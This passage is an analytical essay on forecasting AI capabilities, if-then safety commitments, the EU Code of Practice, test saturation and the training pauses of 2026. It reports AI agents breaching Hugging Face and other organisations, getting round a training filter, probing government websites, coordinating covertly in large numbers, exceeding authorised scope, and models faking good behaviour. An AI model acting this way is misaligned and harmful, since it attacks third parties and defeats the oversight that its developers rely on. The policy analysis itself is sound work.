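Without a forecast, the commitment requires a year's pause just when the model is most valuable, so the developer will be tempted to break it. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, where the developer acts when tests suggest the ability is near. A buffer amounts to a crude forecast that the next model won't improve by more than the buffer's width. In the example, it halves the pause if progress is steady, but doesn't help if one model goes from below the buffer to having the ability.

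The developer should also prepare for an earlier date than the one it thinks most likely. Suppose a month of waiting for safeguards costs nine times as much as a month in which finished safeguards sit unused. Under the inventory formula used earlier for buying compute, the developer should then have the safeguards ready early enough that the crossing has only a 10% chance of coming first.

A vague forecast can be enough for a developer to prepare in time. Pimpale and colleagues' RE-Bench forecast had an interval of nearly eight years, but a developer that had prepared for its start would have been ready a few months before models matched human experts. Preparing for the earliest plausible date for every ability would be expensive, though, so narrower forecasts are still worth having.

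### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to forecast their models' capabilities. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, they divide serious risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above what the model has reached. For each risk with such tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

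Other parts of the Code sometimes require companies to act on these estimates. If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must act before going further with the model, for example by restricting its release. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model and for how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that has repeatedly underestimated its models would presumably have to leave a wider margin. Before releasing a model, a company must also tell the EU's AI Office how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how the abilities of future versions may differ.

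The forecasting rule doesn't limit how wide a forecast may be, so a company could justify a range that hardly affects its plans. The AI Office may also have struggled to check the estimates. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the Office was responsible for tracking the latest AI developments and working out what they meant for its work, and recommended a technical foresight unit. They also warned that the AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes a model to be among the riskiest, might soon cover hundreds of models.

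Companies used forecasts in their frameworks from early on. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, required stronger security if OpenAI reached "high" risk or was "forecasted to reach" it. Google DeepMind planned to pause work, or add more precise early-warning tests, if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if necessary. It also reported that its safety and security teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level of safeguards on time.

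All three companies have since rewritten these policies. By November 2025, Anthropic was using version 2.2, OpenAI its second version and Google DeepMind version 3.0, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy again and removed its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

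Anthropic's new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Karnofsky saw roadmaps as a benefit of if-then commitments, because a company that predicts its models' abilities can plan which safeguards it needs by which year. A roadmap is a weaker restraint without a promise to pause, since a company that falls behind schedule can keep developing its models.

### Does sharing information reduce risk?

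Safeguards and regulations require information about what models can do, but the same information may attract investment. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that it reduces risk overall to share test tasks, results, and descriptions of what existing language models, including "agents" built from them, do well and badly.

Christiano thought that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions. For example, they may protect a model poorly against theft because they think a thief could do little harm with it. Even a careful developer can fail if it wrongly assumes that a model can't distinguish a test from real use. Governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

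Christiano expected sharing capability results to have a much smaller effect on the speed of development. The people pushing AI forward already knew their models well, so published results mostly informed outsiders, and enthusiasts were already investing so heavily that chips and trained researchers were running short. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

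Part of that guess rests on an argument about timing. If better agents speed up AI by one day now, Christiano estimated, about half a day comes back later, because developers have used up easy improvements that they would otherwise have made then. He also thought a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. Measured in present days, the net effect is

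r × v − 1

where r is the share of the day that comes back and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now. With r = 0.5 and v = 2 the net effect is zero, and with v = 3 it is a gain of half a day. Christiano considered values of r from 0 to 0.9 reasonable.

This is now the weakest step in Christiano's argument. If AI systems do more of the research, faster progress now may also bring later progress forward, which would make r negative. METR's finding that AI systems doing AI research caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is some evidence for this. His main argument could still hold with a negative r, though, if better information improves safeguards and policy as much as he expects.

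Christiano also argued that agents that solve problems in steps people can follow are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. A commenter on his post expected developers to train agents on whole tasks instead, which would make the agents' reasoning harder to check. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so the commenter's expectation looks well founded. The commenter still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

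Another commenter worried that companies would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The evaluators replied that they had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also makes models harder to compare. These precautions reduce the incentive to compete, but leave less information for forecasting a particular company's next model.

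Ajeya Cotra, who was planning to fund better measurements of AI abilities, asked 47 other safety specialists whether the work would do more harm than good. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative (Cotra 2023, *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study*). Eleven had felt torn at first. Most respondents accepted the risk of faster progress, but their answers aren't independent evidence that they were right. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano.

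Nate Soares feared that tests would create a false sense of security, and he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities appeared. Christiano's argument is weak where Soares is right about the lack of a plan, because information reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.

### When every model passes the test

Most safety tests are easier than the dangerous task. A developer can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so it may ask the model difficult biology questions instead. A model that does badly probably can't guide someone through making a weapon, but the developer learns much less from a good result, because answering questions is only part of the task.

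Suppose one in ten new models has the dangerous ability, and all of those pass the easier test. If 30% of the harmless models also pass, a model that fails does not have the ability, and one that passes has a 27% chance of having it. Once the test saturates and every harmless model passes too, the chance after a pass is 10%, the same as before the test.

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and that some of the relevant benchmarks had already saturated. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which had saturated the tests that the company had used to rule out a higher level of risk from automated AI research. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace a junior remote colleague, and they said no. Their judgement was informed, but outsiders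 have less reason to trust it than a test they could repeat.

Harder tests are slow and expensive to make. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of work. If models can usually complete tasks that take a person up to 16 hours, and that limit doubles every four months, it will reach 32 hours in four months and 128 hours in a year. A test of 32-hour tasks that takes a year to build could therefore be out of date before anyone uses it.

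Apart from their bearing on investment, saturation forecasts help evaluators plan when to replace safety tests. If evaluators expect a test to saturate in eight months and need 12 months to replace it, they are already four months late. They can also decide in advance what to do if no replacement is ready. The cautious choice is to treat a model as dangerous when nobody can show that it isn't. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, when it applied the safeguards for "high" hacking ability as a precaution.

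### What caused the pauses of 2026?

In August 2026 a written threshold led OpenAI to restrict work on a model before its release. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level in its framework, so it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed 25 days later that Astra had reached that level. This is close to how an if-then commitment with a buffer should work. However, less than three weeks before the pause, OpenAI had learned that its own agents had probably attacked another company, which may have made it more cautious.

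In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting external hacking tests and pausing riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

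OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links this pause to an agent that got round a filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press links it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, incidents triggered the pause. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That decision was based on measurements of the model's behaviour rather than its capability.

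Most of these pauses were therefore responses to incidents, and the others were responses to a threshold or test result. None of the companies attributed a pause to a forecast of when a model would reach some ability. This record probably understates how useful forecasts are, because a developer that prepares its safeguards in time has no reason to pause, and its preparations rarely make the news. Still, the pauses came after agents had attacked real organisations, which foresight was supposed to prevent.

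Concern about the future played a larger part in the calls to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise sets a capability at which a company must stop. But evaluators with inside access could improve forecasts, since outsiders otherwise see only the models that companies release.

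### Abilities that forecasts miss

Some abilities appear abruptly, and forecasts are least reliable for tasks that no existing model can do. Dangerous tasks with many steps are likely to be among these, so forecasts could fail for the tasks that developers most need to predict.

Developers can partly solve this by testing the steps separately, because progress shows up there first, as in the earlier ten-step example. Some safeguards also work against dangers that nobody has predicted. Karnofsky points out that many risks call for the same protection against theft of the model, so a developer can build that protection without knowing which ability will come first.

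Capability forecasts don't help with dangers that nobody thought to measure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the time of the Hugging Face attack, and that about 700 had joined in the attack. A forecast of how well one agent can hack wouldn't have predicted that hundreds would cooperate. Developers therefore need to monitor their models in use even when their forecasts are good.

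### Commitments under competition

A company can also change its commitments when they become inconvenient. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* is a thought experiment about what people would have promised in 2020, such as a pause if models appeared to deceive people or fake good behaviour. Models have since done such things, and development continued. It is easy to choose thresholds in hindsight that models have already crossed, but the thought experiment illustrates how an ability can seem alarming in advance and ordinary once models have it, which is a good reason to write thresholds down early.

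Anthropic's change of policy is more direct evidence. A company that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival, without making the world safer. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists a safety framework for each of five companies, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company should work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. If the exception didn't require proof, two companies that each believed the other was less careful could both use it, and neither would slow down. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem by assessing both companies in the same way.

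Karnofsky, who never expected voluntary promises to be enough, saw them as a way to find out which tests and safeguards work, so that governments could later require them by law. The EU has partly done this. In the United States, the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

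The events of 2026 don't settle how much promises to pause matter. Anthropic paused some training in August, six months after it had dropped its promise to pause, so companies sometimes stop without one. But the pauses were partial and lasted only a few weeks, and a company that needed a year to build safeguards would be under much more pressure to continue training.

### Computing capacity that builds up during a pause

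A long pause may also make the next step larger. If developers stop training bigger models while suppliers keep delivering chips, the developers will have far more compute when they resume. Suppose the compute a developer uses for training runs grows fivefold a year, and it normally trains a new model every six months, so each model uses about 2.2 times as much compute as the last. After an extra year's pause, the next model could use 11 times as much. A buffer designed for ordinary steps might be too narrow for a step that large, and the model could cross a threshold without warning.

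Christiano makes a related argument for spending early. He thinks the world would be safer if somebody had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, because further progress would then have been more expensive and easier to regulate. But he also believes that time is more valuable when AI systems are powerful, which favours a pause shortly before a dangerous threshold over one long before it.

The build-up during a short pause is negligible. At fivefold yearly growth, two weeks add about 6% to the available compute. During a long pause, the build-up may be smaller than this simple calculation suggests, because chipmakers would have less reason to expand if they expected the pause to last, and algorithms would improve more slowly if developers also cut back on experiments. Some of the new chips would serve customers, although a company could switch many of them to training.

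Developers can also avoid the jump by increasing compute in stages after the pause and testing the model at each stage. They would have to agree on the size of those stages before the pause began, because each would have a strong incentive to use all its new chips as soon as the pause ended.
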